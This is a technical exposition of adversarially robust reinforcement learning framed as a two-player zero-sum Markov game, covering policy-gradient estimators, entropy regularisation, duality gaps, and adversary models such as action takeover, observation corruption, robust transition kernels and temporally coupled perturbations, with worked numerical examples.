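# Adversarially robust reinforcement learning as an entropy-regularised two-player game: gradient variance and convergence of min-max training

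## Background: policy gradients and zero-sum games

Adversarially robust reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program to keep working under adverse conditions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. This behaviour can depend heavily on details of the simulator, such as joint friction or sensor accuracy, and fail when they change. The robust variant adds a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the agent's actions, observations or surroundings and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent meant for actual use is called the protagonist.

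Both learners usually improve by following gradients estimated from a finite batch of simulated runs, so the gradients are noisy. The learners also push the same objective in opposite directions, so they may cycle instead of converging. Many methods therefore add an entropy term, a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the game better behaved.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single agent acting over time. It has a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$,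 often the weights of a neural network, and is written $\pi_\theta$.

Running the policy produces a trajectory $\xi=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(\xi)=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and the objective $J(\theta)$ is the expected value over starting states. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Game theorists often interpret discounting as a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, with rewards counted in full until it stops.

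### The policy gradient

To improve $\theta$ by gradient ascent one needs $\nabla J(\theta)$, which looks awkward because $\theta$ affects which trajectories occur. Let $p_\theta(\xi)$ be the probability of a trajectory. Since $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\nabla\sum_\xi p_\theta(\xi)R(\xi)=\mathbb E\big[R(\xi)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

That is the form from which *History-Gradient Aided Batch Size Adaptation for Variance Reduced Algorithms* (2019) starts. The probability $p_\theta(\xi)$ is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and only the action probabilities contain $\theta$. Everything about the environment drops out:

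$$\nabla\log p_\theta(\xi)=\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each term on the right is a score function, the gradient of the log-probability of an action. The agent can compute its own scores without a model of the environment, so the method works with only a simulator.

Cutting trajectories off after $H$ steps and putting the scores back into the expectation gives the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one trajectory,

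$$g^{\mathrm R}(\xi)=\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_h\Big).$$

Many papers use the name for policy-gradient methods in general, as *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) notes, but here it means only this formula.

REINFORCE multiplies every score by every reward, including rewards that arrived before the action in question. Those products contribute nothing on average. In any state the score has mean zero, because $\sum_a\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$, and a reward already earned is a constant by the time the agent picks its next action. They do contribute noise. Dropping them gives the GPOMDP estimator of Baxter and Bartlett (2001), which *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) sets beside REINFORCE in this form, up to the numbering of the steps:

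$$g^{\mathrm G}(\xi)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{h}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\gamma^h r_h.$$

For a run of three steps with scores $u_0,u_1,u_2$, REINFORCE sums nine products of a score and a discounted reward. GPOMDP keeps six and drops $u_1r_0$, $u_2r_0$ and $\gamma u_2r_1$, which have mean zero. By the same argument, subtracting a constant baseline $b_h$ from each discounted reward leaves the expectation unchanged. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes such a baseline in its GPOMDP formula to reduce the variance further.

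For a batch of $B$ independent trajectories, either estimator becomes a plain average:

$$\widehat\nabla J(\theta)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}g(\xi_i),\qquad g=g^{\mathrm R}\ \text{or}\ g^{\mathrm G}.$$

Averaging divides the variance by $B$ but does not remove the bias from cutting trajectories off at $H$. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods* that a large enough $H$ makes this bias negligible.

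### Two players: the zero-sum Markov game

Now add the adversary. A two-player zero-sum Markov game has the same ingredients as an MDP, except that both players choose an action at each step, $a$ for the protagonist and $b$ for the adversary, and the pair determines both the reward $r(s,a,b)$ and the next state. Zero-sum means that the adversary's reward is $-r$. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses exactly this model for robust training. With protagonist policy $\pi_\theta$ and adversary policy $\nu_\phi$, a single function serves both players:

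$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,b_t).$$

The protagonist maximises it over $\theta$ and the adversary minimises it over $\phi$.

The gradient formulas carry over almost unchanged. The log-probability of a trajectory now contains $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ and $\log\nu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)$, so differentiating in $\theta$ leaves only the protagonist's scores and differentiating in $\phi$ leaves only the adversary's. One batch of trajectories gives both gradient estimates. The protagonist then takes an ascent step and the adversary a descent step. Neither player needs to see the other's actions. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies players who observe only the state, the reward and their own moves.

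If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP in which the fixed opponent is part of the environment. An optimal policy in that MDP is a best response. When both players learn, each player's update changes the other's environment, so single-agent guarantees no longer apply automatically.

If the protagonist commits to a policy and the adversary then picks a best response, the protagonist gets the robust objective $\Phi(\theta)=\min_\phi J(\theta,\phi)$. The most it can secure this way is the max-min value, $\max_\theta\min_\phi J$. If the adversary commits first instead, the outcome is the min-max value, $\min_\phi\max_\theta J$. Committing first never helps, so max-min is at most min-max. The two values can differ widely, as in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the protagonist wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who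 must commit to one side always loses, so max-min is $-1$ and min-max is $+1$. If the players can randomise, each can show heads half the time, and both values become 0.

Shapley proved in 1953 that randomisation closes the gap in zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions. There is a pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$, a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other:

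$$J(\pi,\nu^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\nu^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\nu)\qquad\text{for all }\pi,\nu.$$

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) recall in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* that one such pair of time-independent policies works from every starting state. In robust training, an equilibrium protagonist therefore attains the max-min value, which is the best worst case available.

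To measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, one asks what the players could gain in total by switching to best responses. That total is the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}J(\pi,\nu').$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) uses the same quantity under its older name, the Nikaido–Isoda function. In matching pennies, suppose the protagonist shows heads 60% of the time and the adversary 50%. The protagonist cannot gain by changing, but the adversary can switch to always showing tails, which lowers the protagonist's expected payoff from 0 to $-0.2$, so the gap is 0.2. In a large game, finding each player's best response is a full reinforcement-learning problem, and a search that stops short of the true best response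 underestimates the gap.

### Entropy

The Shannon entropy of a policy in state $s$ measures how random its choice is there:

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. A 90/10 split between two actions has about 0.33, an even split has $\log 2\approx0.69$, and an even spread over $n$ actions has $\log n$, the maximum. Because entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own actions, one can pay it out step by step as part of the reward:

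$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_t-\tau_p\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\tau_a\log\nu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

The temperatures $\tau_p$ and $\tau_a$ weight the two entropy bonuses. The adversary's bonus has the opposite sign because the adversary minimises. Positive temperatures change the game and make its equilibrium unique, but they also move that equilibrium. Setting both temperatures to zero recovers the original game.

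### Smoothness, stationary points and the PL condition

Convergence theorems depend on a few properties of functions. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. For example, $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but $x^2$ is not Lipschitz on the whole line for any $L$ because its slope grows without limit. A function is $L$-smooth if its gradient is $L$-Lipschitz. By this definition $x^2$ is 2-smooth, but $|x|$ is not smooth because its slope jumps at zero. For an $L$-smooth function, the straight-line prediction from the gradient is off by at most $Ld^2/2$ over a step of length $d$, which limits how far an algorithm can rely on that gradient.

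For a single agent, Liu and colleagues give the smoothness constant of the return explicitly. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, scores have length at most $G$, and scores are $M$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, then $J$ is smooth with

$$L_J=\frac{MR_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2G^2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With $M=G=R_{\max}=1$, $L_J$ is 2,100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 2 million at $\gamma=0.99$. The step size in their basic convergence theorem is $1/(4L_J)$, which is roughly one ten-millionth at $\gamma=0.99$. Hardly anyone trains with steps that small, so $L_J$ is better read as a worst-case bound than as a guide to setting the step size. In the game without entropy bonuses, $L_J$ also bounds how fast each player's gradient changes with that player's own parameters while the other player is fixed, but it does not bound how the gradient changes when the other player moves.

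A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It need not be a maximum or a minimum, as $x=0$ shows for $x^3$. Theorems usually guarantee an approximate version, $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\le\varepsilon$, and Liu and colleagues stress that such a $\theta$ need not have a high return. For example, suppose a policy makes a single decision, with reward 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and takes the good action with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=-10$, the return and the gradient are both about 0.00005, while the maximum return is 1. The policy has nearly converged by the usual test, even though it nearly always takes the bad action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes these vanishing gradients at poor, near-deterministic policies as a problem of real practical relevance. In a game, a point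 can be stationary for $J(\theta,\phi)$ in both players' parameters or for the robust objective $\Phi(\theta)$, so a claim of convergence is ambiguous unless it specifies which function is meant.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules out bad stationary points. For a function $f$ with minimum $f^*$ it demands

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\ge c\,\big(f(x)-f^*\big)\quad\text{for some constant }c>0,$$

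so the gradient can vanish only where $f$ is already optimal. (For a maximisation problem, read $f^*-f$ on the right.) A PL function need not be convex, which is to say bowl-shaped. Take $f(x,y)=(y-x^2)^2$. Its minimisers form a parabola, which no convex function allows, yet $\|\nabla f\|^2=4f\,(1+4x^2)\ge4f$.

The PL condition also gives a convergence rate. On an $L$-smooth function, a gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers $f$ by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2L)$, which under PL is at least $c/(2L)$ times the remaining error. The error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, which is called a linear rate. Polyak published this argument in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that his condition is weaker than the main alternatives since used to prove linear rates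 without strong convexity. It is still hard for a policy to satisfy. In the one-decision problem above, the squared gradient divided by the error is $\sigma^2(1-\sigma)$, which tends to zero as $\theta$ goes to either extreme, so no single positive constant $c$ works for every $\theta$.

### Why the textbook theorems do not apply directly

Classical saddle-point theory deals with functions that are concave in the maximiser's variables and convex in the minimiser's. One-shot games such as matching pennies fit this description because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Max-min therefore equals min-max, and even when the iterates of simple gradient updates cycle, their average approaches equilibrium.

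The convex-concave structure can fail once a player makes two decisions in sequence. Suppose the protagonist must choose "go" in two successive states to earn a reward of 1, and does so with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Then $J=\gamma pq$, which is 0 at $(0,0)$ and $\gamma$ at $(1,1)$. If $J$ were concave, it would be at least $\gamma/2$ at the midpoint, but it is only $\gamma/4$. If the adversary makes the same two choices and the protagonist's reward is $-1$, convexity in the adversary's probabilities fails in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues construct an MDP whose value is not concave, whether the parameters are the action probabilities themselves or pass through a softmax, the exponential formula that turns arbitrary numbers into probabilities. Cen and colleagues note that the softmax destroys the convex-concave structure even in a one-shot game.

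Daskalakis and colleagues give a single-state example, von Neumann's ratio game, in which the players' actions also affect when play stops. If a round gives an average reward of $\bar r$ and ends the game with probability $\bar s$, the value satisfies $V=\bar r+(1-\bar s)V$, so $V=\bar r/\bar s$. The numerator and denominator are each linear in either player's action probabilities, but their quotient is generally neither convex nor concave. Under ordinary discounting, $\bar s$ is fixed at $1-\gamma$, so this difficulty disappears, but the one caused by successive decisions remains.

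Shapley's theorem still holds, because it concerns policies rather than parameters. But it covers all randomised policies, and a neural network of fixed size may not be able to represent the equilibrium. The max-min and min-max values can then differ, as they do in matching pennies when the players are not allowed to randomise.

Each player's problem also has useful structure when considered separately. When the parameters are the action probabilities, mixed with a little forced exploration, Daskalakis and colleagues prove gradient dominance, which means that if the opponent's policy is fixed, a player with almost no first-order improvement left is almost at a best response. How close depends on the amount of exploration and on how well the starting distribution covers the states that a best response would visit. The bound uses the size of the gradient where PL uses its square, which makes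 it weaker near the optimum, and the two-sided version of PL fails in their setting. Ordinary gradient ascent can exploit gradient dominance when there is only one agent, but they knew of no existing min-max theorem that could do so for two players and had to prove a new one.

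## Deciding what the adversary may perturb

The definition of a zero-sum Markov game does not specify what the adversary's action $b$ does. It could push a robot's foot, falsify a sensor reading or change the friction of the floor. The choice of perturbation determines which real failures the training covers. It also determines whether max-min equals min-max and whether the protagonist has a deterministic optimal policy. The latter matters because many algorithms train only deterministic policies. The table lists the common choices. Both temperatures are zero throughout this section.

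| The adversary's power | What happens in one step | Max-min = min-max? | Deterministic optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate force | $s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ | Yes, if both players may randomise | Not always |
| Takeover with probability $\alpha$ | $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$, otherwise $b$ | Yes, even without randomising | Always |
| Mixed or shifted action | $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, or $a+\delta$ | Yes, if both players may randomise | Not always |
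| Corrupted observation | $a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$ | No general guarantee for memoryless policies | Not always |
| Worst-case transition kernel | $s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)$ with $p\in\mathcal P$ | Yes, if $\mathcal P$ is convex, compact and rectangular | Yes, if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action |
| Perturbations coupled over time | As above, but $\delta_{t+1}$ must stay close to $\delta_t$ | No general guarantee for memoryless policies | Not always |

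### A separate force

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) gave the adversary its own way to act on the simulation. In their one-legged hopper, for example, the protagonist drives three joints while the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. This gives an ordinary zero-sum Markov game in which the force is capped at $F$, so $\|b_t\|\le F$.

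The idea comes from control theory, where engineers treat modelling errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an additional force opposes the robot's motion at its contact points. An agent that withstands the adversary's forces should therefore withstand the modelling errors too. This is a hypothesis, since a force of at most $F$ on the foot can reproduce only errors that act on the foot and don't exceed $F$.

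Both players see the state and move at the same time, so neither knows the other's current action. Shapley's result that max-min equals min-max over randomised policies extends to continuous actions if the action sets are compact and the rewards and transitions are continuous. A deterministic optimum may not exist. For example, if the adversary can push from the left or the right and the protagonist stays upright only by bracing on the same side, the game is equivalent to matching pennies, where both players must randomise.

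### Taking over with probability α

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two models in which the adversary interferes with the protagonist's own actions. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the environment executes the protagonist's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. Both players see the state, and neither knows in advance whose action will count. The executed policy is the mixture $(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\nu$, which amounts to a Markov game with

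$$r(s,a,b)=(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\,r(s,b)$$

and transition probabilities mixed in the same way.

No term contains both $a$ and $b$, and everything convenient about this model follows from that. Write $q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')$ for the value of executing $a$ once and playing the game optimally afterwards. The value of the game then satisfies

$$v^*(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b q(s,b).$$

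The maximisation does not involve $b$ and the minimisation does not involve $a$, so their order does not matter, and a single action solves each. Tessler and colleagues conclude that max-min equals min-max even when both players use only deterministic, time-independent policies, and that the protagonist always has an optimal policy of this kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove the same duality for episodes of fixed length, where the best action may also depend on the step number. They add that the executed policy is within total variation distance $\alpha$ of the intended one, so the probability of any set of actions changes by at most $\alpha$.

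The protagonist still has to take the adversary into account, because $v^*$ includes every future takeover. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The short path pays 10 but includes one step where a wrong action turns the payoff into $-10$. The long path pays 6 whatever the agent does on it. Without discounting, the short path is worth

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 10+\alpha\cdot(-10)=10-20\alpha,$$

which exceeds 6 only while $\alpha<0.2$. An ordinary agent compares 10 with 6 and always takes the short path. A robust agent switches to the long one at $\alpha=0.2$. At the dangerous step itself the two agents would behave identically, so the robust one differs only in staying away from it.

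A takeover can also happen at the fork, where the adversary sends the agent down the worse path. This lowers the fork's value but doesn't change which path the protagonist prefers at a given $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the paths are worth 8 and 6, and the fork is worth $0.9\cdot8+0.1\cdot6=7.8$. At $\alpha=0.3$ they are worth 4 and 6, and the fork is worth $0.7\cdot6+0.3\cdot4=5.4$.

The same separation simplifies training. Tessler and colleagues analyse a procedure that repeats two steps. The protagonist first finds a best response to the current adversary $\nu_k$. The adversary then moves part of the way towards a target policy $\nu'$, which picks the action with the lowest estimated value in each state:

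$$\nu_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\nu_k+\eta\,\nu'.$$

They show that $\nu'$ is also the policy that lies furthest along the adversary's descent direction, so one gradient computation is enough to find it. If $v_k$ is the value of the two policies in round $k$, then

$$\|v_k-v^*\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*\|_\infty.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the error bound shrinks by 10% per round for $\eta=1$ and by 1% for $\eta=0.1$. The theorem assumes finitely many states, exact best responses and exact gradients. Neural networks trained on sampled trajectories satisfy none of these assumptions, a limitation stated in the paper.

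### Mixing into the action, or shifting it

Tessler and colleagues' second model, the noisy action-robust MDP, needs continuous actions such as motor torques. The environment executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$ at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare takeover to a sudden push, and blending to a constant force such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than modelled. The reward is now $r(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)$, with both actions inside the same function, so the value equation no longer separates.

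Their counterexample has one state, actions between $-1$ and $1$, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action, so the protagonist benefits from moving it away from zero in either direction. Take $\alpha=0.1$. If the protagonist commits to $a=1$, the adversary's best response is $b=-1$, which makes the executed action 0.8 and the reward 0.64. If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is $b=0$, and the protagonist gets $0.9^2=0.81$. For deterministic policies, the max-min value is therefore 0.64 and the min-max value is 0.81. For any $\alpha\le0.5$, these values are $(1-2\alpha)^2$ and $(1-\alpha)^2$.

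A protagonist that flips a fair coin between $-1$ and $1$ earns $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2$ on average, which is at least 0.81 for every $b$. This closes the gap, and no deterministic policy reaches the optimum. Under takeover, the optimum for the same reward would be $0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot0=0.9$, and always playing $a=1$ would achieve it.

The example also shows why gradient methods struggle here. When the protagonist plays $a=1$, the adversary's gradient points to $b=-1$. The protagonist's best response to that is $a=-1$, after which the adversary's gradient points to $b=1$, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Smaller steps reduce the swings but don't fix the problem, because as long as each best response is a single action, the adversary only ever adds probability to $-1$ and $1$, while its optimal action is 0. Even an equal split between the two extremes leaves the protagonist with 0.82 instead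 of 0.81.

The gradient gives the adversary's best reply to the protagonist's current policy, but the adversary needs a move that accounts for how the protagonist will respond. To find it, the adversary must solve a small min-max problem in every state. Tessler and colleagues note that an exact method that solves these problems still reduces the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, but that a single gradient computation cannot replace solving them. They still used the simpler gradient method for the noisy model, and describe it as a heuristic.

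Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, shift the action instead. In their action-adversarial MDP the environment executes $a+\delta$, where each component of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$ in size. Blending with $\alpha=0.1$ limits the protagonist's own contribution to 90% of full torque, while a shift leaves its range intact. The worst-case value of a policy is

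$$V(s)=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,a+\delta).$$

The minimum is outside the expectation, so the adversary knows the state and the policy but not the action drawn, and the agent can still benefit from randomising. If the adversary saw the action first, the minimum would move inside the expectation and a deterministic policy would be optimal. Nie and colleagues prove that exact policy iteration reaches the max-min optimum. In practice, they search for the worst $\delta$ with a learned estimate of $Q$, so they don't have to train a second policy.

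### Corrupting what the protagonist sees

An adversary can also leave the robot and its surroundings alone and falsify the protagonist's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalise this as the state-adversarial MDP. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the protagonist some state $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, such as all states within the sensor's margin of error. The protagonist acts on what it sees, and the environment responds to what is true:

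$$a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s)),\qquad s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad\nu(s)\in B(s).$$

Shapley's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that both players see the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in all states at once. They use an environment with three states, but a single decision in one of two states shows why. In state L the action "left" earns 1, in state R the action "right" earns 1, and all other choices earn 0. The adversary can make either state look like the other. A protagonist that trusts its observation earns 0 in both states, because the adversary swaps them. Always going left earns 1 in L and 0 in R, always going right does the opposite, and a coin flip earns 0.5 on average in each. No deterministic policy matches the coin flip in both states. A policy that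 was best in both states would have to earn 1 in each, which is impossible, so the right choice depends on how often each state occurs.

In a game of several steps, memory helps the agent because earlier observations carry information about the current state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) relates the problem to partially observable MDPs, where a single agent receives incomplete observations and optimal policies typically depend on the history. In a finite game of fixed length, max-min again equals min-max if both players can remember everything and randomise, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the game's length.

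*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) restores a deterministic, memoryless optimum by assuming that the true state and every state the adversary may display in its place have the same optimal action. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. The paper argues that exceptions are rare in real environments. L and R are an exception, as is any point where a small difference in position determines whether the agent should brake.

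For a given policy, Zhang and colleagues bound the damage by how much the action probabilities can change within $B(s)$:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\le C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad C=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

Here $V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}$ is the value under the worst adversary and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is total variation distance. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, $C$ is 182 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 19,800 at $\gamma=0.99$. No policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 and 200 for these values of $\gamma$, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound is a reason to penalise policies that react sharply to small changes in observation, but it is of little use as a guarantee for long tasks.

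### Choosing the transition probabilities

In a robust MDP, the adversary picks the transition kernel, the table of transition probabilities, from an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,p).$$

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) formulates the same problem with costs instead of rewards. The model suits uncertain physical parameters, such as mass or length, and transition probabilities estimated from limited data. The protagonist sees the true state, and the shape of $\mathcal P$ determines what the adversary effectively sees. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities independently for each state and action, as if it saw the action first. In an $s$-rectangular set, it chooses independently for each state but must set the probabilities for all actions in that state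 together, before it learns which action the protagonist takes. Without such structure, the problem is NP-hard in general.

Suppose there are two doors with a prize of 1 behind each, and an adversary can lock one of them. If the adversary must choose before the protagonist moves, any deterministic policy gets 0 and a coin flip gets 0.5. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set can represent this threat only by letting the adversary lock each door independently, and therefore both. Every policy then gets 0, so a deterministic policy is as good as any other, but only because the adversary can now lock both doors.

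For sets that treat each state and action separately, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a deterministic, time-independent policy is optimal, and that each time-independent policy has a fixed worst-case kernel. Max-min equals min-max for both kinds of rectangular set if $\mathcal P$ is also convex and compact, because within a state the expected value is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the transition probabilities.

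Tessler and colleagues show that takeover with probability $\alpha$ is a special case of a robust MDP, one in which the adversary perturbs transitions and rewards together over a convex, rectangular set. The user only has to choose $\alpha$ instead of specifying a whole ambiguity set, but the model covers only errors that have the same effect as wrong actions.

Some ambiguity sets yield no interesting robustness. In an $R$-contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-R$, and otherwise the adversary chooses it. The worst next state is the same whatever the protagonist does, so the adversary shifts every action's value by the same amount. Wang and colleagues show that the result is an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor, which makes the robust policy more short-sighted. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.05$, the effective discount factor is about 0.94.

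### Coupling perturbations over time

All the adversaries so far can reverse direction from one step to the next. A real gust of wind that blows south-east now will probably blow in a similar direction a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit to the usual one:

$$\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

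The perturbation $\delta_t$ may apply to observations or to actions. Its size is limited to $\epsilon$, and its change from one step to the next is limited to $\bar\epsilon$. In most of the experiments $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so a full reversal from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ takes ten steps. The second limit has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$, the largest change the first limit allows.

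The adversary's options now depend on its previous perturbation, which becomes part of the state of the game. The protagonist does not see that perturbation, so the game is partially observable even when the adversary attacks only actions. As with corrupted observations, an equilibrium may require memory and randomisation. Liang and colleagues' training method builds up a collection of policies for each player and returns a random mixture of them. They prove that the method approaches an equilibrium when episodes have fixed length and actions are discrete.

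They also report that coupled attacks can do serious damage to agents trained to withstand uncoupled ones. Every coupled attack is also a legal uncoupled attack, so coupling cannot make the true worst case any worse. Their explanation for the damage is that the smaller search space makes strong attacks easier to find. If so, the earlier adversaries had missed the worst case, and the agents appeared robust partly because those adversaries were weak.

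Another way to link time steps is to limit the number of attacks. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the adversary can depart from the nominal dynamics only a limited number of times. The best action in a state may then change as the adversary uses up its allowance, but a time-independent optimal policy exists if the state also includes a counter $k'$ that tracks the allowance.

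### Setting the adversary's budget

Each model has a number that limits the adversary: the force $F$, the probability or weight $\alpha$, the radius $\epsilon$, or the size of $B(s)$ or $\mathcal P$. If the real disturbance lies within these limits, the robust objective $\Phi(\theta)$ is a lower bound on the protagonist's real performance; otherwise the bound fails. It therefore makes sense to start by measuring how large the real disturbance can be. If a robot may weigh 2 kg more than its model assumes, the adversary needs about 20 newtons of downward force. For corrupted observations, $B(s)$ can be based on the sensor's rated error, and for a robust MDP, Wang and colleagues recommend calibrating $\mathcal P$ so that it contains the true transition probabilities.

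The measured rate of faulty actions is an upper limit on the takeover probability, because real faults are rarely the worst possible ones. If a faulty actuator at the dangerous step executes one of two actions at random, half its faults are harmless. The short path is then worth $10-10\alpha$ at fault rate $\alpha$, and the preferred path changes at a fault rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

The same value of $\alpha$ does not imply the same adversary strength in different models. Suppose the dangerous step requires steering right, meaning any positive action between $-1$ and $1$, and the adversary's action is blended with the protagonist's instead of replacing it. If the protagonist steers fully right and the adversary fully left, the executed action is $1-2\alpha$. The short path is then safe for every $\alpha$ below 0.5 and certain to fail above it, whereas the takeover adversary already changes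 the decision at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Setting $\alpha$ too low or too high can reduce the agent's average payoff. If worst-case errors at the dangerous step really occur 30% of the time, an agent trained with $\alpha=0.05$ takes the short path and averages 4, when the long path would have given 6. If they occur 5% of the time, an agent trained with $\alpha=0.3$ takes the long path and gets 6, when the short path would have averaged 9. Setting $\alpha$ too high can be worse when there is no long path, because an agent that may refuse to start, for a payoff of 0, will do so whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5.

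The budget also affects whether training works. In both of Tessler and colleagues' models, when policies are deterministic, the protagonist's gradient is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's by $\alpha$. A very weak adversary therefore learns slowly unless its step size is increased, and a very strong one leaves the protagonist little influence to learn from. When the adversary instead applies separate forces, a budget of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampled trajectories and destabilise learning, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding.

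Theory does not give the right value of $\alpha$, so researchers usually try several. Tessler and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 0.2 on a simulated hopper, scoring each agent on body masses absent from training. Takeover worked best between 0.1 and 0.15, and they chose 0.1 because a larger value gives the adversary more control. Blending showed no clear pattern. With the takeover setting, the robust agent did worse than the ordinary one on an inverted pendulum, and they suggest that the adversary may have been too strong. They also mention letting $\alpha$ vary with the state, which would make sense where faults are more likely in some states than in others.

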